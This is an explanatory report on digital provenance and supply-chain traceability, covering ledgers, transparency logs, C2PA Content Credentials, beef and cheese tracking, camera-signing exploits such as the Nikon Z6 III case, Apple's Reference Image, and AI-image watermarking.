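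AMP dealt with this by keeping manifests in two stores, a permanent ledger and an ordinary database for fast lookups. When a publisher withdrew a manifest, the ledger kept the original and added a revocation entry, while the database deleted the manifest. Browsers would have used the database, so readers would mostly have depended on the store that allowed deletion.

Erasure may also be a legal duty, because the EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right, with exceptions, to have an organization delete data about them. If the coffee entry names the farmer, the ledger's permanence, its main selling point, becomes a liability. The usual remedy is to put only a hash of the name on the ledger and keep the name itself in a database, where it can be deleted. A plain hash is weak protection, because anyone with a list of the cooperative's members can hash every name and look for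 a match. The operator can prevent this by adding a long random number to the name before hashing it, and destroying the number when the farmer asks for erasure. The hash stays on the ledger but can no longer be matched to the name.

Members of a permissioned ledger could instead agree to rewrite the block to remove a farmer's name on request, but they could remove the record of an embarrassing shipment in the same way.

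### Public logs without a vote

Website security also had a problem with record keepers and solved much of it without consensus. A browser accepts certificates from many authorities, so one careless or hacked authority can give an impostor a certificate for somebody else's site. In 2011, hackers broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch authority, and issued a certificate for Google's domains. The signature was valid, and Google had no list of issued certificates where it could have spotted the fake one.

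Certificate Transparency supplies that list. Certificate authorities record the certificates they issue in public, append-only logs. *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, a specification from the IETF, the internet's main standards body, describes the purpose as letting anyone audit both the authorities and the logs, and notice suspect certificates.

Each log has a single operator and no voting. The operator arranges the entries in a Merkle tree, which reduces any number of entries to one hash. With eight certificates, the operator hashes each one, then repeatedly joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, leaving four hashes, then two, then one. The operator signs and publishes that last hash, called the root.

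To prove that the third certificate is in a log of eight, the operator provides a Merkle inclusion proof made up of three hashes: the hash of the fourth certificate, the joint hash of the first two, and the joint hash of the last four. Anyone can hash the third certificate, combine it with these in turn, and check whether the result equals the signed root. Doubling the log adds one hash to the proof, so a log of a million entries needs about 20 hashes, or 640 bytes, and a log of a billion needs about 30.

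A similar proof shows that yesterday's log is the beginning of today's. An operator who has deleted or reordered old entries can't produce one. *TAP* (2022), a paper on transparent data services, describes both proofs and notes that Certificate Transparency relies on a monitor to keep the log consistent. The monitor matters because a dishonest operator could still keep two logs and show them to different people. A vote among honest validators would prevent this, but with a log, people can detect it only if they compare the signed roots they were given and find that they contradict each other.

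Certificate authorities had little reason to publish their own mistakes, so Google used its Chrome browser to make them. Under Chrome's *Certificate Transparency* policy, a website certificate fails to validate unless it comes with signed receipts from suitable logs. Google also tests new logs to confirm that they only grow and stay consistent. The authorities never had to agree with one another or run a node, but the arrangement gives Google a lot of say over which logs count.

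### Where Content Credentials could use a log

Content Credentials already record the order of edits to a single file, since each edit's manifest names the earlier version as its parent, as Leonard Rosenthol of Adobe explained on a W3C mailing list. But two people can edit the same original in opposite ways, and each result will carry a valid history with no record of the other. England and colleagues noted that two publishers might sign the same content, and suggested that browsers could consider only the oldest manifest. A browser can do that only if it has a shared record of which manifest came first. Even then, the oldest manifest may not be the author's, and Po.et had the same weakness.

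Signing certificates offer the closest parallel to websites. C2PA mentions in its security guidance that an attacker might trick a certificate authority into signing with another user's credentials. If authorities logged every certificate they issued, a camera maker or newspaper could check the log for certificates in its name that it had never requested. C2PA publishes a list of the authorities it accepts and another of the products that have passed its checks. These lists show who may issue and receive certificates, but they don't record every certificate issued. A full public record would reduce privacy if individual photographers or devices held their own certificates. *Privacy for C2PA signers* (Paquin, 2026) examines the related problem that an issuer can link a certificate to its holder.

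A log could also help confirm when a credential was signed. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* shows that an attacker can replace a credential's time stamp without detection. An honest time-stamping service issues only the current time, so the replacement would normally be later than the original, and a log entry from March would expose a stamp from June. The white paper proposes the simpler fix of securely binding the time to the signed content, and a log isn't among its main recommendations. Binding is probably the better first step because it needs no new institution and works when someone checks the file offline.

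People have built or proposed most of the pieces. AMP was a working prototype of a public register for media manifests. It gave publishers a signed receipt that could travel with the file, so a viewer could confirm the registration without contacting the ledger. Cédric Fournet, who worked on AMP, also co-wrote *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains* (Fournet, Deshpande and Lasker, 2025), a draft for the IETF that proposes logs for signed statements in any supply chain. The draft isn't specific to media, but its design would seem to suit manifests, since each is a signed statement by a single issuer.

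C2PA's reasons for avoiding a blockchain are not equally strong here. The environmental concern applies to Bitcoin's proof-of-work mining but hardly at all to a permissioned ledger or a log. On scaling, England and colleagues expected up to a billion new entries a day, or about 11,600 a second. Their ledger handled over 30,000 a second with five nodes, although each test entry was only a hash and a copyright line. Complexity is the stronger objection. Somebody would have to run the log for decades, decide who may write to it and persuade the makers of checking tools to reject files without a receipt. Few tools could realistically do that while most pictures have no credentials at all.

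Ledgers have found some use only in storing stripped manifests. IPTC says some of the repositories that match watermarks to records run on distributed ledgers, but most are simple online databases.

### When a ledger is worth having

Time-stamping is the best argument for a public blockchain. A photographer who records a picture's hash on Bitcoin today can show in ten years that the picture existed today, even if the newspaper, the camera maker and every time-stamping company have closed by then. A time stamp from 2018 would disprove a claim that a photo was made by an AI model from 2025. The cost per file is low because a Merkle tree lets one entry cover thousands of files.

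A timestamp shows only that a file is at least as old as its ledger entry. Timestamping also doesn't strictly need a blockchain. Since the 1990s, Surety has published hashes in the classified pages of The New York Times, on the theory that nobody can alter every printed copy. Bitcoin does the same job faster, and anyone can use it.

The other good case for a shared ledger is a group of rivals who need one record but won't accept any member or outsider as its keeper. Kromes and colleagues describe the underlying complaint that most companies in a conventional system can't change the rules a dominant one sets. A ledger with independent validators prevents any single company from delaying an entry, reordering the list or switching it off, which neither a signed database nor a log can do.

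Food Trust looked like such a case, with competing grocers and food brands on one network. But its members all depended on one supplier, IBM. If they trusted IBM that much, a database run by IBM with a public log of its entries might have served them equally well. To get the calculated protection, at least four members must run their own validators on separate equipment, and no single party, including the software's supplier, can have the power to update all the machines. Members also need rules for admitting others, correcting errors and sharing costs. Rivals who can agree on all this have done much of the work of setting up a neutral operator, as banks did with Swift, the cooperative through which they exchange payment messages.

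## How false information gets in at the start

Somebody has to make the first entry, whether rivals share a ledger, appoint a neutral operator or let one company run a signed database. Writers on blockchain call the person, sensor or program that does this an oracle. *Overcoming the Blockchain Oracle Problem in the Traceability of Non-Fungible Products* (Caldarelli, Rossignoli and Zardini, 2020) explains the difficulty by comparing digital coins with a pack of cheese. A bitcoin exists only on its ledger, so the ledger contains its whole history, but a ledger contains nothing about the cheese until an oracle adds an entry. That entry is then hard to change, even if it is false.

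False information at the start is less of a problem for some goods. With crude oil it doesn't matter which molecules arrive, so a port can compare the amount that left one terminal with the amount that reached the next. That check isn't enough for a buyer of beef or cheese, who cares about one particular item. Caldarelli and colleagues also point out that a system's good reputation can make the problem worse. If buyers believe the system is safer than the paperwork it replaced, a fraudster gains more by getting a lie into it.

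### A carton of beef from Australia to China

Chinese demand for Australian beef exceeds the supply, which makes the beef worth faking. In December 2018 the research center Food Agility and the company BeefLedger launched a project to track the genuine product. Mike Briers, who ran Food Agility, promised that blockchain would create an "unbreakable, immutable record" of the meat's journey (Queensland University of Technology, 2018).

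*Evidence-based digital traceability trials for beef exports to China* (Veen, 2021) describes three trials that the software company Aglive ran between November 2019 and March 2020 with Macka's, a producer and exporter of Black Angus beef. Every pack, carton, pallet and container had a printed code and a matching digital token on a ledger. Workers scanned the codes along the way, and each company used its own key to record that it had passed the tokens on.

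A carton on this kind of route passes at least five points where somebody puts in a fact that the ledger cannot check:

1. On the farm, the farmer completes an electronic declaration that covers, among other things, the animals' health. Its accuracy depends on what the farmer knows and is willing to admit.
2. At the meat plant, a worker labels a carton and scans the label. The entry would look the same if the worker had filled the carton with meat from another herd.
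3. At loading, somebody scans the container. Aglive uses a "Russian doll" method, in which scanning the largest unit also moves the tokens for everything inside it. This saves a lot of work, but that one scan also asserts that every carton is present when nobody has looked.
4. In transit, a sensor may report the temperature. The ideal for chilled export meat is -0.5°C, according to Meat & Livestock Australia, the industry's research and marketing body, which says it is hard to know where cooling fails and who is responsible. A sensor beside the container door says little about a carton in the middle, and a driver who puts the sensor in a working refrigerator gets a perfect record for spoiled meat.
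5. In China, a processor may open the carton, cut the meat into smaller portions and pack it under new labels. From then on, the record depends on the processor's word that the meat that went in is the meat that came out.

Software can catch some errors at these points. Aglive's platform analyzes data before adding it, and a program could easily reject a carton scanned in Sydney and then in Shanghai an hour later, but it can't reject a plausible lie. Matt Higginson, a partner at the consulting firm McKinsey, told Supply Chain Dive that the rules for agreeing on new entries verify who provided the data but not the data itself. He also cited an industry estimate that 35% to 40% of data in supply-chain systems are faulty, so many false entries are probably honest mistakes.

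The trials in Veen's report could show that people were able to scan cartons along the whole route, but they reveal little about what happens when a partner lies, because the partners were cooperating and had little reason to cheat. The report's claim that the trials demonstrated a "trusted and effective approach" also warrants some caution, since Aglive prepared the report and the project tested one system with one exporter.

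### "Immutable garbage"

Warwick Powell, BeefLedger's chair at the 2018 launch, was later the lead author of *Garbage In Garbage Out* (Powell, Foth and colleagues, 2021). The paper drew on an ongoing project that used a blockchain with networked sensors and scanners to track beef exports from Australia to China. It concluded that a blockchain does not fix the quality of the data these devices supply, and that the data on it "may simply be immutable garbage". Because Powell had helped to promote blockchain beef, this admission carries more weight than the same remark from an outside critic.

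The paper proposes that designers aim for common knowledge instead of absolute truth. In game theory, a fact is common knowledge when everyone involved knows it, everyone knows that the others know it, and so on without end. For the carton, this would mean that the meat plant, the shipper and the importer all see the same statement about its contents and know that the others have seen it too. A shared ledger suits this purpose well. An importer who accepts "20 kilos of chilled Angus" at the dock can't easily claim a month later to have expected something else.

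Powell and colleagues also want to use mechanism design, meaning rules and payments that encourage the behavior the designer wants. A typical tracking system records what has happened. Theirs would also reward each company for making the next step go well, for instance by paying a shipper more if the importer confirms that the meat arrived cold.

The argument is theoretical and has an obvious gap, because companies can share common knowledge of a false statement. If the distributor and the retailer both profit from selling cheap beef as Angus, they can agree on the label, and the shopper they are cheating has no part in the agreement. The proposal seems strongest where the parties' interests conflict, as when a seller wants to report a high weight and a buyer wants to pay for a low one.

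BeefLedger tried something similar in practice. It says it landed the first blockchain-credentialed shipment of Australian beef in China as a proof of concept, using a procedure that required several signatures on outside data instead of one. This makes lying harder because a fraudster has to recruit accomplices, but how much harder depends on how independent the signers are. BeefLedger was also concerned about people swapping the product during distribution, where contracts and penalties would have to make the swap unattractive. In a follow-up, *Strengthening consumer trust in beef supply chain traceability*, Cao, Powell and colleagues tested a prototype with Chinese consumers and proposed a way to reconcile human and machine reports.

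### The cheese that already had an inspector

Caldarelli and colleagues found that the oracle problem was fairly mild at the San Rocco Dairy, a cooperative of 19 mostly small family farms in northeastern Italy, best known for its Asiago cheese. The dairy began using a blockchain, apparently the public Ethereum chain, in September 2018 and sold its first cheeses with the new label in January 2019. Customers who scanned the code on the package could see an identifier for the farm, the amount of milk, the results of the milk analysis, and when each batch entered and left the main stages of production. The researchers visited the site three times and conducted 19 interviews, mostly with people from the cooperative.

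Asiago is a protected designation of origin, a legal status reserved for cheese made in a set area by a set method. Producers have to document every phase, and a certification authority checks the documents. The cooperative chose Asiago for the blockchain because these checked records already existed. Staff had little reason to alter the records when they typed them into the ledger, since the authority already had the same figures.

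So the reliability of the first entry depended mostly on the inspector. Caldarelli and colleagues write that without such a third party, the data on the ledger would be no more trustworthy than what a company prints on its own label. They also admit that when there is one, "doubts arise as to the need for a blockchain".

They give the blockchain the benefit of the doubt, arguing that it protects the authority's information in places the authority can't reach. One executive said that Asiago was famous in California but that only a few of the wheels sold there were genuine. But the researchers found no strong evidence that the ledger protected anyone's trust, and the dairy could have put the same inspected data on a signed web page. The dairy did learn from the project that it had to pack the cheese itself, because a retailer or contractor who attached the code could attach it to anything.

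### Audits, tests and penalties

Inspection can fail too, because inspectors are people. *Trust but verify*, a paper on blockchain contracts, argues that blockchain's supporters propose people as trusted oracles, even though auditing research shows that people are the weak link in almost every system of internal controls because they can make mistakes, collude or take bribes. The paper calls this the "Oracle Paradox". Adding a second inspector helps only if the first one can't easily bribe them.

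A laboratory can test where a product came from without relying on the record. Cattle live on local grass and water, so the mix of trace elements and isotopes (heavier or lighter versions of the same element) in their meat varies by region. Petty (2021), in *Beef Export Supply Chain Tracking*, describes an Australian pilot of this "marker" technology, which would let the industry test whether meat labeled Australian came from Australia. *Supply Chain Integrity*, from Australia's national science agency, CSIRO, lists genomic and other markers that researchers have tried on beef and cherries. CSIRO is designing its model so that nobody can identify an individual farm from the data. A test like that could detect Brazilian beef in an Australian carton, but it couldn't distinguish Macka's beef from a neighbor's.

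Petty's report is mainly about a blockchain pilot for Wagyu beef, with three planned shipments and an app to collect customers' opinions. The parties never executed the contract, so the project never began. The report still includes the expected results, such as that blockchain and sensors could significantly reduce food fraud.

Tests work best when combined with penalties. Suppose a distributor replaces 50 cartons in a shipment of 1,000 with cheaper meat, at a profit of $50 each, or $2,500 in total. A laboratory that tests 20 cartons at random and makes no mistakes will find at least one fake about 64% of the time (1 − 0.95^20), so a penalty above roughly $3,900 would make the swap unprofitable on average. Losing access to the market would cost the distributor far more. Supply Chain Dive suggested shutting out companies that enter wrong data, such as a false grade for a diamond. Higginson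 thought organic certifiers would still need human auditors.

A signed record helps here by showing which company vouched for the carton, so the right one is penalized. IBM's Nigel Gopie described this as a digital trail "leading back to each participant's door". An ordinary database with signatures provides the same trail.

### The Nikon that signed a picture it hadn't taken

A camera is also an oracle. It measures light and signs a record that it took a photograph, and unlike a person, it can't be bribed. On August 27, 2025, Nikon (2025) released firmware 2.00 for its Z6 III, its first product to support Content Credentials. Photographers could request a certificate through Nikon's cloud service and load it onto the camera, which would then add a signature and equipment details to each picture. Nikon aimed the service mainly at news organizations and creators, and said it would let users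 prove that a photo came from a Nikon camera.

Within days, a photographer named Adam Horshack got a Z6 III to sign a picture that it had not taken. PetaPixel's *Nikon Z6 III’s C2PA Functionality Has a Significant Security Vulnerability* describes how he did it with two cameras, only one of which had a certificate:

1. With the camera that had no certificate, he photographed a graphic that he had made in Photoshop, reading "Hacked by Horshack!"
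2. He moved the memory card to the camera with the certificate.
3. He turned on Multiple Exposure, a mode that blends several shots into one, and selected the picture on the card as the first shot.
4. He set the blending to "Light", which keeps the brighter of the two shots at each point. Then he left the lens cap on and pressed the shutter. The second shot was entirely black, so the finished picture came from the first.
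5. The camera signed the result, and the Content Authenticity Initiative's online checking tool accepted it.

Nikon confirmed the problem on September 4, eight days after the release, and suspended the service. PetaPixel's *Nikon Can't Fully Solve the Z6 III's C2PA Problems Alone* reports that Horshack then used AI to generate a picture of a pug flying an airliner, encoded it in Nikon's raw file format and grafted it onto the structure of a real Nikon file. The camera signed that as well. His first picture had at least been a photograph, but this one was AI-generated, and the signed file reproduced it pixel for pixel.

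Nikon then told its users that it would revoke every certificate it had issued, and that the credentials on their existing pictures could no longer serve as proof of provenance. Common checking tools, however, did not look for revoked certificates by default. Horshack thought Nikon had done everything it could, but the real photographs of honest early adopters still lost their credentials along with his fake ones.

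The signature correctly showed that a key inside a certified Z6 III had signed exactly this file, and Horshack did not break any cryptography to get it. But people wrongly took the signature to mean that the file showed what was in front of the lens. Nikon's engineers had in effect assumed that every picture reaching the signing step came from the sensor, but Multiple Exposure also let in pictures from a memory card.

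Nikon had excluded at least one other route. A footnote to its announcement says that the camera doesn't add provenance data to pictures that users edit in the camera. PetaPixel suggested either refusing unsigned pictures in Multiple Exposure mode or not signing that mode's results. Both changes are simple, but an attacker needs only one route that the camera maker has missed.

Machine errors also spread differently from human ones. A dishonest farmer corrupts the records of one farm, while a firmware flaw lets anyone who owns that camera model forge pictures. However, Nikon could stop issuing certificates for the whole model at once, while no single step would stop all dishonest farmers.

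### Statements that somebody typed

A manifest can contain much that doesn't come from a sensor, such as the place, a caption or the names of the people in the picture, which a photographer or picture editor may type in. If an editor at the local paper labels the flooded street with the wrong town, the program signs the mistake along with everything else.

The C2PA standard deals with part of this by letting a program list the assertions it made itself separately from those it gathered elsewhere, so that the signer doesn't have to vouch for both. This helps readers only if the checking tool displays the distinction clearly. The coalition's product-testing program can establish that software follows the rules, but it can't check what users type.

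Times and locations recorded by the device are only somewhat more reliable. The owner can set the clock on most cameras, and a phone can report a false location if its software has been modified. Apple's security engineers argue that a time stamp from the device's own operating system is far from adequate when a photograph is needed as proof.

### Moving the signature closer to the light

The Nikon case suggests signing pictures earlier, before other software can alter them. Google's Pixel 10, released in August 2025, partly does this. Its camera app attaches Content Credentials to the photographs it takes, a security chip protects the signing keys, and Google checks that the phone and app are genuine before it issues a certificate. But the app signs a picture only after the phone's software has processed it.

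Engineers sign the finished picture because processing would break a signature on the sensor's raw data. Each point on a typical camera sensor records only one color, and software has to work out the other two, correct for the lens and adjust the brightness before anyone can view the picture. But if the phone signs only at the end, an attacker can feed false data into the line between sensor and processor, or take over the operating system and replace the picture before it is signed.

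Apple (2026) announced a different solution with the iPhone 18 Pro and Pro Max on September 9. Six days later its security team published a technical description, in which Apple (2026) splits the job in two. The phone first creates a signed "digital negative", and Apple's servers later develop it into a picture:

1. The photographer turns on Reference mode, and the main camera's sensor restarts in a state where its own firmware can't modify the pixels. The sensor signs the raw data immediately after capture. It uses a key that it generated on the factory line, according to Gregory (2026), in *Will Apple’s ‘Reference Image’ Feature Help Defend Against AI Manipulation?*
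2. A separate security chip signs the few details that come from outside the sensor, such as the focal length and digital zoom. These can't change the pixel values.
3. The phone fetches a signed time token from Apple about every 15 minutes and keeps the latest one, which proves that the picture is no older than that. After the shot it requests another, which proves that the picture is no newer. A phone without a connection can still take the picture, but the gap between the two times grows.
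4. If the photographer wants a reference image, the phone sends the negative to Apple's Private Cloud Compute, servers that Apple designed so that even its own staff can't see the data. They check the signatures and confirm that the sensor belongs to that phone. Then they do the minimum processing needed to make the picture viewable and sign it with Apple's signature.

The photographer gets an ordinary picture to edit freely and a reference image to compare it with. A person erased from the ordinary picture still appears in the reference image. Tsai's *Apple Reference Image* (2026), a software developer's blog post, quotes Apple's promise that outside experts can examine the software that develops the image. Horshack's method should fail here, because a file on a memory card has no signature from the sensor and the servers would reject it.

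As a second check, an Apple AI model scores whether the raw data has the physical characteristics of one of the company's sensors. If the pictures from one camera drift too far from what the hardware should produce, Apple can withdraw all of them. Apple keeps how the model works private, and Sam Gregory accepts that publishing this would help attackers. His organization, WITNESS, began building tools for trustworthy video about fifteen years ago, after people had dismissed real footage from places like Syria as fake. He calls Apple's design the most reliable yet for showing that a photo depicts reality. Apple briefed him before the launch, but he also worked on the guiding principles for C2PA, so he had no obvious reason to favor Apple's rival design.

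Apple's Reference Image is a rival to C2PA, or at least a separate system. Apple presents it as an improvement on C2PA, arguing that C2PA attaches provenance data after capture, that an attacker can compromise any step in the editing chain, and that viewers can't detect the compromise. *The iPhone Is Getting a 'This Is Real' Button in iOS 27*, an August 2026 PhotoWorkout article based on test versions of Apple's software, had already concluded that the design did not use Content Credentials. Apple lets other developers display reference images in their apps, but a newspaper that receives pictures from iPhones and Nikons will need two kinds of check.

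The criticism of C2PA is fair about the moment of capture but less fair about what happens afterwards. Reference Image can show that a published picture differs from the original, but it doesn't record who made the changes or why. Content Credentials can, so a news desk could use both. At launch, photographers in China and the EU could not take reference images at all. Elsewhere, they have to turn the mode on before the shot, so somebody who films a sudden explosion with the normal settings has no reference image.

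### A photograph of a screen

Even a camera with a perfect sensor signs an image of whatever light reaches it, including light from a monitor. In a recapture attack, someone makes a fake picture, displays it on a good screen or prints it, and photographs it with a genuine camera. The new photograph has a valid signature, and its pixels are unaltered since capture. Its time bounds are also correct, which can make matters worse, because someone who rephotographs an old picture of a flood gets cryptographic proof that the new photograph was taken that day.

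Developers raised this objection soon after Apple published its design, according to InfoQ's *Apple Reference Image Signs Photos at the Sensor* (2026). Gregory notes that specialist capture apps have checked for pictures of screens for some time, and that Apple's paper does not specify whether its fraud analysis does the same. An analysis that checks whether the data came from a real sensor wouldn't necessarily catch a recapture attack, because the attacker uses a real sensor to photograph the screen.

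*Scoop* (Liu, 2025) presents a defense from researchers at the University of California, Irvine, and Microsoft. Some phones have a depth sensor that measures the distance to each part of a scene by timing how long light takes to bounce back. Scoop compares these measurements with the depth that an AI model estimates from the picture. If the picture seems to show a street stretching into the distance but the sensor measured a flat surface 40 centimeters away, somebody has probably photographed a screen. Scoop highlights the mismatch for the viewer.

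Leaving the decision to the viewer seems right, because people photograph flat things for honest reasons. A reporter's picture of a campaign poster would show the same mismatch. The check also needs hardware that most dedicated cameras lack, and it catches only flat copies, so it would miss a scene staged with actors, which has real depth.

Recapture takes the forger a little effort, since glare or the screen's pixel grid can reveal the copy, but a forger needs only one good attempt. A capture signature can reliably rule out only pictures that never passed through a camera.

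### What an AI generator knows about its own output

False entries like those in the beef trials rarely arise with AI watermarks. When Google's or OpenAI's system generates a picture, the developer knows the picture is synthetic because its own software made it. The encoder can run on every output without relying on a farmer, a scanner or a camera.

Edited photographs are a harder case. Apple said in September that it would add Google's SynthID watermark in a later software update and apply it to most edited images, depending on the edits. If a photographer uses AI to remove a trash can from a genuine picture of a protest, the picture may then carry an AI watermark. The watermark is accurate if it means that an AI tool changed something, but a reader could wrongly take it to mean that the protest never happened. Someone who wants to discredit the picture could run it through an AI editor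 to add the watermark.

The larger weakness is that making the entry is voluntary, and every developer that stays out adds a source of unmarked pictures. Even a company that labels AI content can miss some of its own. According to 9to5Mac, Meta has missed manipulated media from its own models.

Open-weight models are the hardest case, because even a willing developer has little control over them. Their makers publish the weights, the billions of numbers a model learned in training, and anybody can download them and run the model on their own computer. The watermark encoder is often a separate step that runs after the model has produced the picture. Stability AI's original code for Stable Diffusion, a popular image model from 2022, included such a watermark, and a user could switch it off by removing a line of code. Companies don't see the output of private copies, so they can't add the mark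 afterwards.

Developers can instead train the model so that every picture it makes already contains the pattern, which leaves no separate step to remove. This stops casual users, but someone who has the weights can train the model further until the pattern fades, though this may reduce picture quality. Developers also can't recall older, unmarked models that people have already downloaded.

The people who most want to deceive can most easily avoid the watermark. A student who makes an illustration with a popular chatbot gets it automatically, but someone who wants to fake a flood before an election needs to find only one capable model that doesn't add a watermark.

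## The link between the record and the thing

Suppose the cooperative's clerk types the right weight for sack 41, and the local paper's camera signs a real picture of the flooded street. Both records are true, but the coffee record helps a roaster only if the sack on the warehouse floor is sack 41, and the manifest helps a reader only if the picture on the screen is the one the camera signed.

### Codes, tags and silos

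Most traced goods are linked to their records by a printed code. A QR code stores a number or a web address, so anyone with a phone and a printer can copy it, and the copy opens the same genuine record. A forger who buys one real pack of coffee and prints its code on 500 packs of cheap beans gives all 500 the real pack's history.

The operator can counter this by giving every pack its own code and flagging codes scanned too often or in two cities at once, but that works only if shoppers scan. If 2% of them do, 500 copies of one code produce about ten scans, which a program would notice. A more careful forger copies 500 different codes once each. The operator then sees a double scan only when the buyers of the real pack and its copy both scan, which happens for about one pair in 2,500. Even then, the scans don't show which pack is fake, so the buyer of the real one may get the warning.

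A tag with a chip is harder to copy. The chip holds a private key. When a phone sends it a random number, the chip signs the number, and the phone checks the signature against the manufacturer's public key. A photograph of the tag is useless because it can't sign the new number the phone sends each time. But the signature proves only that the chip is genuine. Someone can peel the tag off a bag of single-origin coffee and stick it on a bag of other beans, and the check will still pass. Some tags break when anyone removes them, but a forger can collect the empty bags and refill them.

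Straubert and Sucky (2021) point out in *How Useful Is a Distributed Ledger for Tracking and Tracing* that companies usually track a package and not its contents. They also give the example of a silo that stores produce from several farmers. If a mill pours 60 tonnes of certified beans and 40 tonnes of ordinary ones into the same silo, no record can show which farm a given bag came from. The mill can still promise to sell no more than 60 tonnes as certified, and a ledger could help an auditor check the totals. This is honest bookkeeping and may well send money to the right farms, but a shopper who pays extra for a certified bag could take home beans from any farm that supplied the silo.

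A weak link between the record and the goods also undermines automatic payments, one of blockchains' main attractions for business. A program on the ledger can pay the seller as soon as the buyer records that the goods have arrived, but a dishonest buyer can record that they never came. Straubert and Sucky add that a buyer who controls this entry could just as well pay through its own accounting system.

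In the spring of 2021, the researchers surveyed experts by email at eight companies, ranging from a food producer to an online retailer. None of the companies tracked its goods along a whole supply chain, and only one expert mentioned the kind of dispute over records that blockchains are supposed to settle. The rest worried more about the cost of equipment and the difficulty of connecting many different computer systems. Eight companies can't represent an industry, but the researchers chose them for their experience with tracking in general, so their answers are probably less biased by enthusiasm for blockchain than those from pilot projects. The paper concludes that an error-free, tamper-proof link between a physical thing and its digital record exists in very few cases and is often impossible.

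### Why gems are easier

A diamond is one of the exceptions because its identifying marks are part of the stone. A grading laboratory weighs it, measures its dimensions and angles, and maps the tiny flaws inside. Anyone who later has the stone, the report and the right equipment can measure the stone again and compare the results with the report. To swap the stone without detection, a thief would need another diamond with the same weight, proportions and flaws.

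Many diamonds also have their report number laser-engraved on the edge. GIA warned in 2021 that it had received laboratory-grown diamonds engraved with the report numbers of natural ones. Its graders could catch them because the stones did not quite match the measurements in the genuine reports. A buyer who read the number through a magnifying glass and looked it up online would have found a genuine report for a different diamond.

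The link also has to survive cutting, which often removes about half of a rough diamond's weight and most of its original surface. De Beers registers rough stones, so somebody has to scan each one before and after cutting and show that the polished stone could have come from that piece of rough. This takes expensive equipment and trained people, which makes sense for a diamond worth thousands of dollars, but less sense for the tiny diamonds around the edge of a ring and none for goods as cheap as coffee beans.

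### A picture that shrinks

A hash identifies a file roughly as a grader's measurements identify a diamond. A laboratory can still recognize a diamond with a small chip, but a file no longer matches its recorded hash after any change. A news site typically makes several sizes of each photo for phones, tablets and large screens, and only the size whose hash the publisher recorded on the ledger will match.

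If a ledger stores only exact hashes, a search for any other size of the picture finds no entry, which is also the result for a doctored copy or a picture that nobody registered. The publisher can register every size it makes, but not the versions other people create when they crop the picture, compress it or send it to a friend.

Content Credentials handle part of this better because the manifest travels with the file. If the hash doesn't match, the user still learns that somebody signed the file and that it has changed since.

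### Hard binding

C2PA calls the exact tie between a manifest and its file a hard binding, and allows only one in each manifest. It is awkward to make because the manifest sits inside the file it describes. In a JPEG, the manifest has to come before the image data. A program can't hash the whole file and then insert the manifest, since the insertion would change the hash, and it doesn't know how big the manifest will be until it has signed it. The program gets around this roughly as follows:

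1. It reserves an empty space in the file that is large enough for the finished manifest. The specification suggests starting with 25 kilobytes of padding for the signature alone.
2. It declares this space an exclusion range, meaning bytes that the hash will skip, and hashes everything before and after it.
3. It writes the hash into an assertion, together with the start and length of the skipped range.
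4. It adds a hash of this assertion to the claim and signs the claim.
5. It puts the finished manifest into the reserved space and adjusts the padding so that nothing else in the file moves.

A validator checks the signature, reads which bytes to skip, hashes the rest and compares the result with the signed value. For JPEG and PNG files, C2PA now prefers a version of this check that lists the file's named sections and hashes those.

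Excluding the manifest itself from the hash is harmless, since the signature protects its contents. But a program may also exclude other parts of the file. A photo usually has metadata outside the manifest, such as the camera settings, time and GPS position. C2PA says programs should include this metadata in the hash where possible, which leaves the choice to the manufacturer.

Google's Pixel 10 Pro puts a photo's GPS position in an exclusion range, which the signature does not cover. In *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media*, Enis Golaszewski and colleagues were therefore able to replace the location in one of these photos with a false one without a signing key. A validator called ProofMode Verify did not detect the change and displayed the false location.

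Somebody could use this method to make a picture of a real flood appear to come from another town, though not to add water to a picture of a dry street. The false location may be enough to deceive viewers. People have long misled others by putting false captions on genuine pictures, and here the false caption appears inside a tool that is supposed to check such claims.

The exclusion is reasonable because a photographer may want to delete the location before publishing without breaking the signature. The white paper argues that extra signatures could handle such deletions and that the hash should cover the whole file. C2PA's specification offers a narrower defense, that a signer isn't responsible for a GPS position in ordinary metadata, even when the hash covers it. Under the specification, a signer who wants to vouch for the position should copy it into a signed assertion.

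Under that rule, the excluded GPS data carried no guarantee. But few users will know the rule, and the validator showed the unsigned position. The easiest fix is probably for validators to display a location only when it comes from a signed assertion. According to *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media*, the Pixel 10 Pro and version 2.3 of the standard incorporated some of the team's suggestions, but version 2.4, from April 2026, addressed none of the team's concerns.

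### How manifests disappear

Removing a manifest takes no skill, because everyday software does it by accident. When someone uploads a photo, the platform usually decodes the file into pixels, shrinks the picture and encodes a new file. The manifest isn't in the pixels, so the new file lacks it unless the platform's code copies it over. Goedecke gives the example of a picture that loses its manifest when someone sends it as a Facebook message and then downloads it again.

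Copying the old manifest across wouldn't be enough, either. The new file has different bytes, so the hard binding would no longer match, and a validator would report tampering. To preserve the history, a platform has to sign a new manifest that records the resizing, as an editing program does. C2PA recommends that programs sign as rarely as possible, because signing takes work and may involve contacting online services. Goedecke estimates that the data also take up tens or hundreds of kilobytes per file. At 100 kilobytes each, a billion pictures would need another 100 terabytes of storage.

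A screenshot breaks the link even more simply. The phone saves what its display shows, and the display shows only pixels.

Publishers also lose manifests on their own websites, in the software that stores articles and the networks that deliver them. IPTC's *Frequently Asked Questions on C2PA Content Credentials* (2026) advises newsrooms to reconfigure these systems and sign every size of every picture. It also reports that LinkedIn shows the "cr" pin on a picture with valid credentials but strips the manifest from the copy it displays. A reader who saves that copy can't check its credentials in another tool.

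IPTC says credentials are removable by design, because plenty of software deletes metadata for good reasons and forcing it to stay could cause other problems. That is reasonable, but it means a file whose manifest somebody removed on purpose looks the same as one that lost it in an upload or never had one. For example, Android Authority reports that photos from older Pixel phones show no credentials on a Pixel 10, because the older camera app did not add them.

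### Soft binding

To recover a lost manifest, a program needs a link that still works after the file's bytes change. C2PA calls this a soft binding. It is based on what the picture looks like rather than on the file's exact data, and it can be an approximate fingerprint or a watermark.

To make one simple kind of approximate fingerprint, a program shrinks the picture to an eight-by-eight grid of gray squares, then writes a 1 for each square that is brighter than average and a 0 for each of the others. A smaller or more compressed copy gives almost the same 64 digits, while an unrelated picture typically differs in about half of them. The publisher stores the digits in a database next to the manifest, and a checking program later looks for the closest entry. But two different photos of a pale sky above a dark street may have very similar fingerprints, so Young and colleagues recommend that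 a person review possible matches, and conclude that fingerprints can't deliver high confidence.

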